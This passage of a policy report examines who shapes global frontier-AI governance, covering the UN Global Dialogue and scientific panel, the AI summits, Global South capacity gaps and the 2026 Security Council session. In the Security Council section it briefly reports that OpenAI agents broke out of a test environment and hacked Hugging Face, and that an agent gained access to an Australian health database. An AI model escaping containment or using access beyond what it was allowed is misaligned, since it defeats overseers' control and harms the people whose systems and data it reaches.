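Another argument for bilateral talks is the risk of misunderstanding. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, warn that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. If an American system accidentally damaged a Chinese network, officials would need to explain this within hours, and a large forum would be too slow and too public. This is a strong argument for a bilateral channel for handling incidents, but a weaker one for setting general rules bilaterally, because those are not needed within hours.

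Sun denies that such cooperation would create a "G2", in which two powers run AI governance for everyone. He suggests that the United States and China encourage Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle of human control over nuclear weapons, and then take it to the UN. That would widen support for the principle, but countries that joined later would again be endorsing a text that others had already agreed.

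Bessent's account of the talks gives other countries more reason to worry. According to the Fudan analysis, he said that the United States would put its best practices and values into AI models and "roll those out to the world". Third countries might have to accept safety rules, or limits on access, they had no part in negotiating. The incident channel raises a similar problem, since an accident could harm a country that neither Washington nor Beijing had any duty to inform.

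Schoemaker argues that countries with little AI capacity face a choice between the United States and China as patrons. He values the UN because governments can take part there without choosing a side. However, the United States sent only working-level officials to the UN's Global Dialogue in July. Singapore's use of Chinese models and Tanzania's plan to support models from both countries suggest that governments do not yet have to choose only one. But a government needs engineers, money and experienced negotiators to keep both options open.

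## Why do countries that have a seat often have little influence?

Saint Kitts and Nevis, one of the smallest UN members, will co-chair the second session of the UN Global Dialogue with South Korea. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), one co-chair must come from a developing country. The two co-chairs choose the main topics and write the summary, and this pair will also lead negotiations among governments on shared priorities. A small country can therefore set the agenda of a universal forum, but few countries get to co-chair. The influence of the others depends on whom they can send, what those people know, and which experts wrote the evidence they are given.

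### Practical barriers

Many governments have few officials who understand frontier AI. *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* (Bąk, Sarin and Mak, 2026) argues that these governments cannot negotiate confidently with the companies that build the models, and may end up leaving their lawmaking to foreign consultants.

Even India relies repeatedly on the same people. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, is India's nominee to the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report. He also sits on the UN's scientific panel and heads a centre that helped found a research network for the Global South. This may reflect his reputation more than a shortage of experts, since Canada's Yoshua Bengio also holds several such posts. But when two meetings clash, a country with only one such expert, or none, cannot send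 an expert to both.

The cost of travel is another obstacle. The General Assembly created no travel fund for the Dialogue. Instead, it encouraged governments, companies, foundations and other donors to pay for participants from developing countries and to disclose their contributions. A delegation's attendance may therefore depend on a donor, which could be a company with an interest in the outcome.

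The Dialogue alternates between Geneva and New York, and its next session will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Participants will need permission to enter the United States, which some delegates to the General Assembly did not get in September 2026. *The Great UN Guest-List Purge* (Bociurkiw, 2026) reports that Uganda, which usually sends 30 to 50 officials, could send only five because of visa problems. Iranian state media said the United States had refused visas to members of the president's delegation, including his communications team, according to AFP's *US refuses visas for Iran UN delegation members* (2026).

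Washington also refused visas to a high-level delegation from Palestine, a UN observer, although Palestinian diplomats already accredited in New York could still attend (Associated Press' *Trump administration again denies visas for Palestinian delegation* (2026)). If the same thing happens in May, most governments will still have resident diplomats attending, but those diplomats cover every subject on the UN's agenda. The governments' AI specialists mostly work in national capitals, so they would need visas.

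Visa decisions can also depend on political ties. One of Bociurkiw's sources said Colombians had found it much easier to get visas since a president endorsed by Donald Trump took office in August. A year earlier, the United States had revoked the visa of the previous president, Gustavo Petro. Davis found that geopolitical alignment predicts who joins a club, and it may also affect who can attend a forum open to everyone.

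Uganda's figures on delegation size are among the few published, and they concern the General Assembly. There appear to be no published figures on delegation size or speaking time at the AI summits or the Dialogue, so it is impossible to say whether, for example, African delegates spoke less than European ones in Geneva.

The evidence on language concerns AI research more than diplomacy. Okolo and Raji note that many university courses on AI are in English, which limits who can become an expert. Developers also test most models mainly in English. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example from Malawi, recorded by Digital Watch. The local expression for a pregnant woman's waters breaking literally means that she has thrown away water, so a health chatbot that translates it word for word could miss an emergency. A government that wants to raise this kind of failure has to explain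 it to foreign experts who would not find it in their own tests. But there seems to be no documented case of a delegation losing an argument at an AI forum because of language.

Short notice is a problem mainly at the summits, which have no permanent secretariat. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes unclear procedures that lead to "last-minute engagement efforts". It is mostly about civil society groups, which the organisers in Delhi kept out on the day heads of state attended. Governments face some of the same uncertainty, because they learn the host and theme only from one summit to the next. The UN gives more notice. In August 2025 the General Assembly decided where the Dialogue would meet in both 2026 and 2027.

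Meetings on AI also come close together. Between 15 June and 16 July 2026, governments met for the G7 summit at Évian, the Pax Silica summit in Washington, the UN Dialogue in Geneva and the signing of the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. Few countries could attend all four, but a government that wanted to follow them needed several teams or one official to cover them all. The UN held the Dialogue alongside another AI conference in Geneva, which saves a journey but can force a small delegation to choose between sessions held at the same time.

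The barrier most specific to frontier AI is lack of access to the models. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, said in Delhi that evaluating a model requires access to it, and that many of his colleagues have to work from the outside. An outside tester can usually question the public version of a model but cannot switch off its safeguards to see what it could do without them. Thigo also cited shortages of computing power and of people trained in red teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. When governments discuss which test results should delay a model's release, a delegation with no access has to rely on other countries' results without being able to check them.

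### The UN scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was meant to narrow this gap by giving every government the same evidence. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and publish a yearly summary of research for the Dialogue.

The UN invited applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and received more than 2,600 from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*). The secretary-general then recommended 40 names to the General Assembly. His criteria were expertise, a mix of disciplines, and regional and gender balance, with "due consideration" for government nominees. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*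 described the position as unpaid, which favours people whose employers can spare them.

The General Assembly appointed all 40 members of the panel in February 2026, by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The United States, which had asked for the recorded vote, called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, and Ukraine objected to the Russian member's ties to a state-owned bank, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

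The other 72 member states did not vote. Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion* reports that small island states and smaller African countries were disproportionately absent, and interprets this as quiet dissatisfaction. But a small mission may have had nobody free, and a busy ambassador had little reason to attend because the result was never in doubt. A country can also lose its vote by falling two years behind on its UN contributions. At the same meeting, the Assembly noted that Ghana, Togo, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had paid enough to bring their arrears below that limit.

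The panel looks well balanced by nationality. Its members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. The table compares members' nationalities with the countries of their main employers, based on the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*.

| UN regional group | UN member states | Panel members by nationality | Panel members by employer's country |
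|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 8 | 2 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 10 | 7 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 3 | 2 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 4 | 2 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 15 | 24 |
| Not clear from the biography | Not applicable | 0 | 3 |

The Western European and Others Group has 15 of the 40 members by nationality but 24 by employer. Two members are American, but 11 work for American organisations, or eight without the three at Google DeepMind, the health charity PATH and a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya.

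Of the eight African members, only Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria and Joyce Nakatumba Nabende of Makerere University in Uganda clearly have African employers. The member from Saint Kitts and Nevis, Alvitta Ottley, teaches at a university in St. Louis, Missouri. Kherroubi Garcia (2026) similarly found, in *Diversity of Thought and Experience*, that nine members are based in the United States and three in Africa.

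The selection rules allowed this. In June, negotiators drafted a limit on the number of members with the same nationality (United Nations, 2025), and in July they drafted one on the number with the same affiliation (United Nations, 2025). The final text allows no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation. Princeton and ETH Zurich each have the maximum of two. But no rule stops 11 members from working for 11 different employers in one country.

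How much this matters depends on what the panel is for. Kherroubi Garcia argues that people who move abroad keep their knowledge of home and gain experience elsewhere. This is a good reason to value the mix of nationalities, because a Senegalese scientist at Princeton may notice problems that her American colleagues miss. But her post does little to build a laboratory in Dakar or give Senegal's negotiators someone to consult before a meeting. Envoy describes this as inclusion through individual mobility, with little gain in a country's own capacity.

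Members of the UN's AI panel also do not represent their governments. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts, while the Global North opposed any route for government influence (Council on Foreign Relations, *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*). Independence makes the panel more credible as a source of science, but it also means that the eight African scientists on it do not speak for African governments.

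### The International AI Safety Report

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the second edition of a separate scientific report that governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit. It focuses on risks from the most capable systems, so it matters more to discussions of frontier AI than the UN panel's broader work does.

The International AI Safety Report's Expert Advisory Panel has nominees from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. Twenty-seven of the 29 countries (93 per cent) attended the Bletchley summit. Three of the 29 are African: Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. The United States had a nominee in July 2025 but is not on the 2026 list.

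The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* lists the advisers as nominees of the 30 nations "invited to the UK AI Safety Summit" and of the three organisations. The 30 are the 28 countries that attended the summit at Bletchley plus Mexico and New Zealand. If this description is accurate, Britain invited Mexico but not South Africa or Sweden.

A government with a nominee on the advisory panel has no control over the text. The advisers gave only technical feedback on drafts, and the writers had full discretion over the content. Bengio and colleagues list 33 writers below the chair, two of them independent. Nearly all the other 31 work at institutions in Europe or North America. The clearest exception is Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing. None of the 31 has an employer in Africa or Latin America. The list does not give nationalities, so it cannot support the comparison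 made for the UN panel. The senior advisers, who also reviewed drafts, are slightly more varied and include professors from Brazil, Chile and China.

The two expert bodies share several people. Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the UN panel, and at least three other members of the UN panel advised on the report. It makes sense for both to want the same leading scientists, and the overlap should help them avoid contradicting each other by accident. But it also means a country that took no part in the first body had fewer well-known candidates for the second.

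### Weak research at home

Countries with little AI safety research of their own have few experts to nominate and little evidence to present. Iluobe and Selvan compared African AI policies by reading each document in full and rating it by hand. All 13 national strategies strongly emphasize development. Iluobe and Selvan rated only Morocco's and Nigeria's high for safety, and they rated six low: those of Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal and Zambia.

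AI safety can be divided into "proximate" safety, which concerns near-term harms such as disinformation and biased algorithms, and "structural" safety, which concerns risks such as the concentration of power, the loss of human oversight, and advanced systems that pursue harmful goals. African governments wrote about the proximate harms but said very little about the structural risks, which are closer to the subject of the forums on frontier AI.

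The ratings describe what governments publish, which may differ from what their officials know or say in private. Ethiopia's strategy, for example, was rated medium-high for safety, but its leaders' speeches were rated low. Most African states have no AI strategy, so Iluobe and Selvan expect the continent as a whole to pay less attention to safety than the countries they sampled do.

A shortage of research can reinforce itself. If a country has no researchers testing advanced models, its delegates have no findings of their own to present, and the discussion relies on tests designed elsewhere. According to work by Ireri and colleagues, cited by Iluobe and Selvan, such tests do not transfer reliably to African settings, where languages and infrastructure differ. The results then seem less relevant to local problems, so a government has less reason to pay for research or send a specialist to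 the next meeting. Talented researchers also leave; Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42 per cent of top AI researchers move abroad, and the membership of the UN panel shows where some of them go.

Research groups in the Global South have started to respond. On 20 February 2026, during the Delhi summit, five organisations launched the Global South AI Safety Research Network, which its founders also call the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. They are Digital Futures Lab in India, Ravindran's centre in Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio in Brazil and the International Innovation Corps. Urvashi Aneja, who runs Digital Futures Lab, said that many countries in the Global South were unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon. Independent researchers could meanwhile supply evidence from the places where people use AI.

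The network announced five projects for its first year:

- tests of how well models work in different languages
- a classification of gender-related harms
- guidelines for governments that buy AI systems
- better evaluation methods, with a focus on effects on jobs
- an assessment of AI tools for doctors

Thigo welcomed the new network as "timely but also late". He complained that other countries had spent three years building AI safety institutions while leaving out the Global South. The network of government safety institutes, whose only member from the region was Kenya, had begun work 15 months earlier, and its members had already started to agree on methods for testing advanced models. Thigo wanted the new network to set up regional branches, hold a yearly red-teaming exercise and publish its own safety report. He also argued that choosing benchmarks is a form of power, because whoever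 writes a test decides which harms count.

The new network can give delegations better evidence, but its members are research and civil society organisations, and it gives no government a seat. None of the five projects focuses on the most dangerous abilities of frontier models, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. That choice reflects what the founders see as most urgent, and perhaps also what they can study without special access to the models.

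### Do some governments simply have other priorities?

A government may have little influence because it has chosen to spend its time on other things. Officials who face shortages of electricity, teachers and hospitals could reasonably treat frontier AI as a problem for richer countries. Iluobe and Selvan describe this as seeing safety as a luxury good, and accept that the view has some merit. They add that the loss of human oversight is harder to turn into a policy than disinformation or a breach of privacy, which have identifiable victims and fit existing laws.

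They still consider the explanation incomplete. Some of the harms have already reached African countries, so governments are not just postponing a distant problem. Technology companies also help decide which issues governments treat as urgent, so governments set their priorities less freely than it seems.

Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, go further and reject the idea of a trade-off between safety and development. A ransomware attack on Costa Rica in 2022 hit more than 20 government agencies and cost the economy about 2.4 per cent of a year's output, and more capable AI could make such attacks more frequent. This is a good argument for investing in safety, but it does not show that governments already want to. A minister's decision not to invest could be deliberate even if the minister is wrong about the risk.

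The United States is the clearest example of a country that limits its participation by choice. It has more AI expertise than any other country, yet it voted against the UN panel and sent only working-level officials to the Dialogue in Geneva. It loses little by this, because its companies build many of the leading models and it can bargain with China directly. A country without those advantages loses much more by staying away, even if it chooses to.

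In poorer countries, lack of capacity is hard to tell apart from low priority, since a government is unlikely to rank a risk highly if nobody on its staff has studied it. Morocco and Nigeria provide some evidence that interest alone is not enough, since neither has a place in the network of safety institutes. Applications to the UN panel suggest that experts in many countries want to take part, but they applied as individuals and their governments may not share their enthusiasm. A better test would be to offer several governments money, training and access to models, and see which accepted.

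## What happened to the discussion of frontier AI when more countries took part?

A common worry is that larger meetings will produce weaker texts on frontier AI. More governments bring more concerns, such as jobs, languages and electricity supply, and a text that all of them can accept tends to leave out contentious points. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes this as the central tension of any universal process, because including every country gives a forum legitimacy but makes it harder to agree on substance.

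Between 2023 and 2026, the main AI meetings grew from 28 countries to more than 160, and their final texts contained less and less about the most capable systems. This seems to confirm the worry that wider participation reduces attention to frontier AI. But the trend could have other causes, because the hosts also differed, American policy changed and AI advanced a great deal.

| Meeting | Countries present | Countries endorsing | What the outcome text contains on frontier risk |
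|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 | 28, plus the EU | A warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models |
| Paris, February 2025 | Over 100 | 58, plus the EU and the African Union Commission | Praise for the Bletchley and Seoul summits' work on AI safety, but no frontier risk by name |
| Delhi, February 2026 | Over 100 | 71 to 90 | No reference to frontier AI |
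| UN Global Dialogue, Geneva, July 2026 | 163 | None, as there was nothing to sign | Four areas of convergence, none of them about frontier AI |

The attendance figures are not quite comparable. The count at the start of the Paris text includes countries with participants of any kind, so a country could be included because one of its companies or universities took part. The Delhi figure counts delegates' countries and comes from *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by IAPS, an American think tank. In Geneva, the two co-chairs wrote a summary of the discussion that does not commit any government.

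Bletchley had the narrowest subject of the four, and its organisers had chosen a small group to discuss it. The declaration names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern. Its main achievement was what the UK government, in the chair's statement, called "an initial mutual understanding of frontier AI", and it set no rules for testing. Six months later in Seoul, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out the thresholds at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. Almost the same countries took part, and the frontier commitments became more specific even though the official theme had widened.

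### The Paris and Delhi summits

The Paris text is mainly about access to AI, its effects on work, its use of energy and its value to the public. In the version that the Prime Minister of Canada published, the signatories commend the two earlier summits for advancing cooperation on safety and note the voluntary commitments that companies made there, but add no commitment of their own on frontier AI.

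Newcomers alone don't explain this, since 22 of the 28 countries from Bletchley also signed the Paris text, which left out the catastrophic harm they had warned of in 2023. The best-known refusals also came from the original group. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign, while China and Germany did, according to MIA's *US and UK opt out of international call for regulated AI use* (2025).

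A year later, India chose "demonstrable impact" as the aim of the Delhi summit, with panels on how to spread AI in finance, healthcare and agriculture. IAPS found that the New Delhi Declaration consisted largely of aspirational language taken from earlier UN resolutions. The declaration reflected none of the urgency about frontier AI expressed in some of the speeches. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said early forms of superintelligence might be a couple of years away, and proposed an international body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought that AI with general human-level abilities could arrive within five years.

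The companies' promises also became weaker. In Seoul, developers had agreed to assess the risks of their models, define what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or release any model whose risks they could not keep below that level. In Delhi, they agreed to share anonymised information about how people use AI and to improve testing in different languages. Seoul's stricter terms had limited effect, because several companies never published the safety frameworks they had promised.

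The number of countries present does not easily explain this change, because companies made these commitments voluntarily and additional governments at the summit had no vote on them. The host's priorities and the political climate are more likely explanations.

Delhi was also the first of the summits that people could attend without an invitation. In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) count 600,000 recorded participants, compared with just over 1,000 in Paris and 100 at Bletchley. They still see Delhi as continuing the shift in Paris, with hosts moving away from governance and safety and towards innovation and promoting national companies.

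### The UN Global Dialogue in Geneva

The Global Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July 2026. The co-chairs' summary counts delegations from 163 countries, more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations from outside government, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), from a blog on international law, gives higher figures of more than 4,200 participants and nearly 170 states, perhaps because it counts registrations. Tanner and colleagues describe all 193 UN members as having sat at the same table, but by the co-chairs' count at least 30 of them sent nobody. (It is a coincidence that 163 is also the number of countries missing from the frontier forums.)

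The United States sent only a working-level delegation. Its speaker, Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, talked about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. The EU's speaker, a senior Commission official, asked for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

Opening the forum to everyone changed who ran it. The co-chairs were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, two countries that had not signed the Bletchley or Seoul texts. They oversaw six months of consultations and wrote the 18-page summary. But they could not choose the themes freely, because the General Assembly had already listed them in its resolution of August 2025. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* shows how the organisers grouped the themes into clusters and cites the paragraphs of the resolution they came from.

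Safety was one of the four clusters. The United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3* is a transcript of a session on "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" that lasted nearly three hours. According to IISD, a research institute that follows UN meetings, the UN's scientific panel also presented its first report, which warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The report found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while methods for controlling the agents lag behind. The panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

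Delegations from 163 countries had the chance to hear about frontier risks, more than at any of the three summits. But the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the "four areas of emerging convergence" that the co-chairs identified, and frontier risks are not among them. The first area is AI's promise for development, "provided its opportunities are weighed against its risks" and countries build capacity as well as gain access. The second is the divide in computing power, data and skills. The third is human rights, particularly protecting children from harm. The fourth is cooperation, since no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

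The list of areas of convergence includes only what most participants agreed on. Frontier risk's absence from it shows that the subject was not common ground in Geneva, but delegates may still have discussed it at length.

### What the consultation measured

Before the Dialogue, the UN received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups, including companies, researchers and civil society, ranked safety first. This looks like clear evidence that a forum run by governments from every region will put safety second.

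The result is harder to interpret because a government could choose both capacity-building and safety. The OECD's reply (2026) shows that the form listed themes from the General Assembly's resolution and asked each respondent to choose up to four priorities for urgent action. The ranking shows how often respondents chose each theme, but not how strongly they felt about it or whether they would give it up for another.

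"Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" also covers much more than frontier risk. For example, a research centre in Delhi and a digital rights coalition asked the UN to move its idea of safety "beyond frontier risks like nuclear and biosecurity" (CCG and GNI, 2026). They wanted more attention to cybersecurity, human rights, democracy and the treatment of workers who label data. Someone who ranked safety first may therefore have wanted less discussion of frontier AI.

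Capacity and safety can go together. In Geneva, Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab called the lack of oversight capacity "one of the least-discussed AI divides", according to eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade. The partnership reports that developing countries need help with evaluating systems, setting standards for government purchases and reporting incidents. A government that asks for this kind of capacity is asking for the means to take part in frontier safety. The consultation puts such requests under the same heading as requests for cheaper chips, which are a different matter.

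Governments nonetheless spoke more about access to technology. EJIL: Talk! found that they raised it throughout their statements but said very little about which forum should stop AI from becoming a threat to peace or security. Governments also disagreed about principles. The EU, Australia and Uruguay mentioned human rights in their statements, but the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, did not.

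Tanner and colleagues summarised a later discussion, without naming the speakers, in which participants gave the Dialogue mixed reviews. Several called the result a glass half full, and more than one saw it as the first real chance for Global South governments to shape the direction of AI governance. Others thought the Dialogue's discussion too abstract. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the main proposal from Geneva, a "Dialogue of Dialogues" that could not bind the United States or China but would link existing initiatives so that countries could agree on shared terms and comparable ways to report incidents.

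### What governments asked for in September 2026

Two months later, AI was one of the main subjects at the annual meeting of world leaders at the UN General Assembly. It came up in 128 of 194 statements, whereas only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The count includes any mention of AI, so it shows how far interest had spread but not how many governments were concerned about frontier systems.

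The statements collected in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) show that countries outside the frontier forums do not have a single position.

Several leaders wanted a say in the rules for AI. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that AI would affect every state and so needed "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". South Africa's foreign minister wanted Africa to have a role in writing the rules, and linked this to the minerals the continent supplies. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI.

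Others were wary of restrictions. Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, delivering the president's statement, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He accepted that people could use AI to wage war, but stressed what it could do for health, farming and schools. President Javier Milei of Argentina objected to regulation on principle. He promised not to regulate pre-emptively and to limit the liability of companies that use AI agents. India's foreign minister defended each nation's right to develop its own models.

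Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took a middle position. He said his government took seriously the calls to slow, or "pace", the development of frontier AI, but warned, "Pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." If the leading countries agree to slow down after their own companies have built powerful models, the agreement could protect their lead and leave everyone else dependent on them. This objection is about who would control a slowdown, so Pakistan could consistently support one it had helped to design.

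These positions do not divide according to whether a country was inside or outside the frontier forums. Nigeria signed at both Bletchley and Seoul, yet it was among the governments most critical of a focus on risk. Pakistan, South Africa and Barbados signed neither text and were more open to controls or common rules. President Donald Trump dismissed concerns about AI risk as a "hoax", according to *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dunya News. The strongest scepticism that month therefore came from the country with the most advanced AI industry. Jahangir and Hendrix chose a few statements to show the range of views, so we cannot infer from their collection how common each view was.

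### The Security Council session

On 23 September the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France, which held the presidency that month, called the meeting. It argued that AI makes it easier to obtain dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, which would bring the subject within the Council's responsibility for international security.

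Recent events had made the topic hard to avoid. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the session, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

The Council has 15 members, but ten of them are elected for two-year terms from all regions, so the session included countries that had not taken part in the frontier forums. One was Pakistan, whose minister made the remark about gatekeeping at the session. Another was the Democratic Republic of Congo, whose foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had too little part in writing. She was speaking in a meeting about loss of control, where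 Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also spoke.

The United States and China took opposite positions. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He had led the American delegation in Delhi, where the United States also rejected global governance of AI. The United States therefore made the same objection at a summit of over 100 countries that said little about frontier risk and in a 15-member council that met to discuss it.

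### Who joined the Finnish-Norwegian call

Two days before the Council met, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched an appeal about frontier AI. The text and first signatories are in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It asks for:

- mandatory testing of models before companies release them, and access for independent evaluators
- common standards and shared reports of serious incidents, with scientific expertise and trusted evaluation available to countries in every region
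- steps by UN members towards an international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and convene governments when AI passes agreed levels of capability

The appeal demands more than the Bletchley Declaration, which neither required testing nor proposed a new institution. It also combines the concerns that the Geneva consultation separated, because the signatories want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI".

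Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21 countries, probably by counting Finland twice.

Half of the 20 countries had signed at Bletchley or Seoul: Australia, Canada, Germany, Ireland, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The other ten had signed at neither: Bahrain, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Latvia, Moldova, Norway and South Africa. The carry-over share from the frontier summits is 50 per cent, compared with 93 per cent between Bletchley and Seoul. Bahrain and Kazakhstan were also among the 118 countries that the UN advisory body counted as absent.

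The new signatories show that interest in frontier AI extends well beyond the countries that attended the first summits. But most of them are European, and several are wealthy countries that had been left out for no stated reason. Kenya and South Africa are the only African signatories, and none are from Latin America or the Caribbean. According to Stanciuc, the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed, so the appeal lacked the support of the governments with the most direct authority over leading developers.

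The list is some evidence against the idea that countries outside the original summits do not care about frontier risk. But a country joins an appeal only if it already agrees with the text, so the list cannot show what the same 20 countries would have written together, or whether a forum open to everyone would have adopted anything as strong.

### Does breadth dilute the frontier agenda?

The four meetings fit the claim that including more countries dilutes the agenda, since the smallest meeting produced the strongest text on frontier AI. But we have only four cases, and the number of countries changed along with several other things that could have had the same effect.

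The host's interests are the most obvious of these. A host that wants to attract investment has little reason to fill the programme with catastrophic risks. During the Delhi summit, the Indian government announced infrastructure pledges of more than $250 billion. A wider subject also gives the host a reason to invite more countries, so a single decision can change both the agenda and the guest list, even if the additional countries have no influence on the text.

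American policy changed when Trump returned to office between the Seoul and Paris summits. Alanoca and Okolo describe the Paris summit as enthusiastic about deregulation and hostile to arguments about safety. Once the US government opposed global rules, a host that wanted American support had reason to avoid them, whether it invited 28 countries or 100.

Companies may also have lobbied for weaker texts. Alanoca and Okolo argue that companies had too much influence over the Delhi summit, and report that they set much of its tone. This is evidence that companies had access to the discussion, but not that they changed the declaration's wording. Company influence can also support the frontier agenda. After Bletchley, some critics argued that the industry had exaggerated the dangers of frontier AI, according to The Next Web's *World first AI safety deal exposes agenda set in Silicon Valley*. If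 they were right, corporate influence helped to put frontier risk on the agenda.

Geneva also differs from the summits in that its themes came from a resolution the whole General Assembly had adopted by consensus. The wide participation may well have weakened the frontier agenda, but that would have happened in 2025, when diplomats negotiated the resolution, not during the two days in July.

Events in Paris in November 2026 allow a better comparison, because the host, the date and American policy were the same. On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration on frontier models, published as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). It covers dangerous misuse, models whose goals differ from their developers' and loss of control. The developers also promised mechanisms to shut down models they operate. That same week, dozens of countries signed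 another French-backed declaration, on protecting children from AI, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026).

The difference in numbers suggests that far fewer governments will sign detailed commitments on frontier AI than commitments to protect children, as supporters of the dilution claim would expect. But France has not said which governments it asked to sign each text, and a refusal could reflect American pressure or doubts about the wording. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the frontier text lacked effective means of enforcement. Even with few signatories, the text did not create binding obligations.

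The nine governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Four of them (Bahrain, Finland, Norway and Sierra Leone) had not signed at Bletchley or Seoul. France had gathered far fewer signatures than at the Paris summit of February 2025, but the text contained far more about frontier risk. The smaller number of signatories may have contributed to this, but so may the July break-in at Hugging Face and the warnings from researchers and executives that followed it. The signatories mention the Security Council session and the Finnish-Norwegian call as groundwork, so wider discussions in September helped prepare the smaller agreement in November.

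Small groups of countries have an uneven record of keeping frontier safety in view, which suggests that broad participation is not the main reason it gets neglected. At the Évian summit in June 2026, the G7 governments discussed frontier models. According to News Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), they asked officials to study how these models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, and considered a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American systems. Pax Silica, which began with seven countries, is mostly about supply chains. Access and economic growth, which supposedly distract universal forums from safety, took up much of the agenda in these small groups too.

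## Should a small group of countries settle frontier AI questions first?

The G7 and Pax Silica have not kept frontier safety at the centre of their work, but starting with a small group may still make sense. A few governments might write better rules than a large meeting would, and other countries could join while the rules still mattered. In 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, Adan set out three reasons why officials in rich countries tend to favour this approach: a small group agrees faster, the risk originates in a few countries, and rules that a few countries settle can spread to the others later. She accepted that each reason had some merit, and that allies or great powers sometimes need to talk alone. But she thought officials underrated the benefits of including the Global South early.

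### Speed, and what a fast agreement leaves out

Every extra government brings its own interests, and in a forum that works by consensus any of them can delay agreement on the text. Adan grants that a larger and more varied group can prolong talks or even derail them. Kerry and colleagues recommend starting with a core group and working outwards in "concentric circles". On guardrails for military AI, for example, they put the United States and China at the centre.

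The network of safety institutes shows how quickly a small group can act. It first met six months after the leaders at Seoul announced the idea, whereas the UN's Global Dialogue held its first session more than ten months after the resolution that created it. The comparison overstates the advantage of a small group, though, because the network's members only had to agree to share methods.

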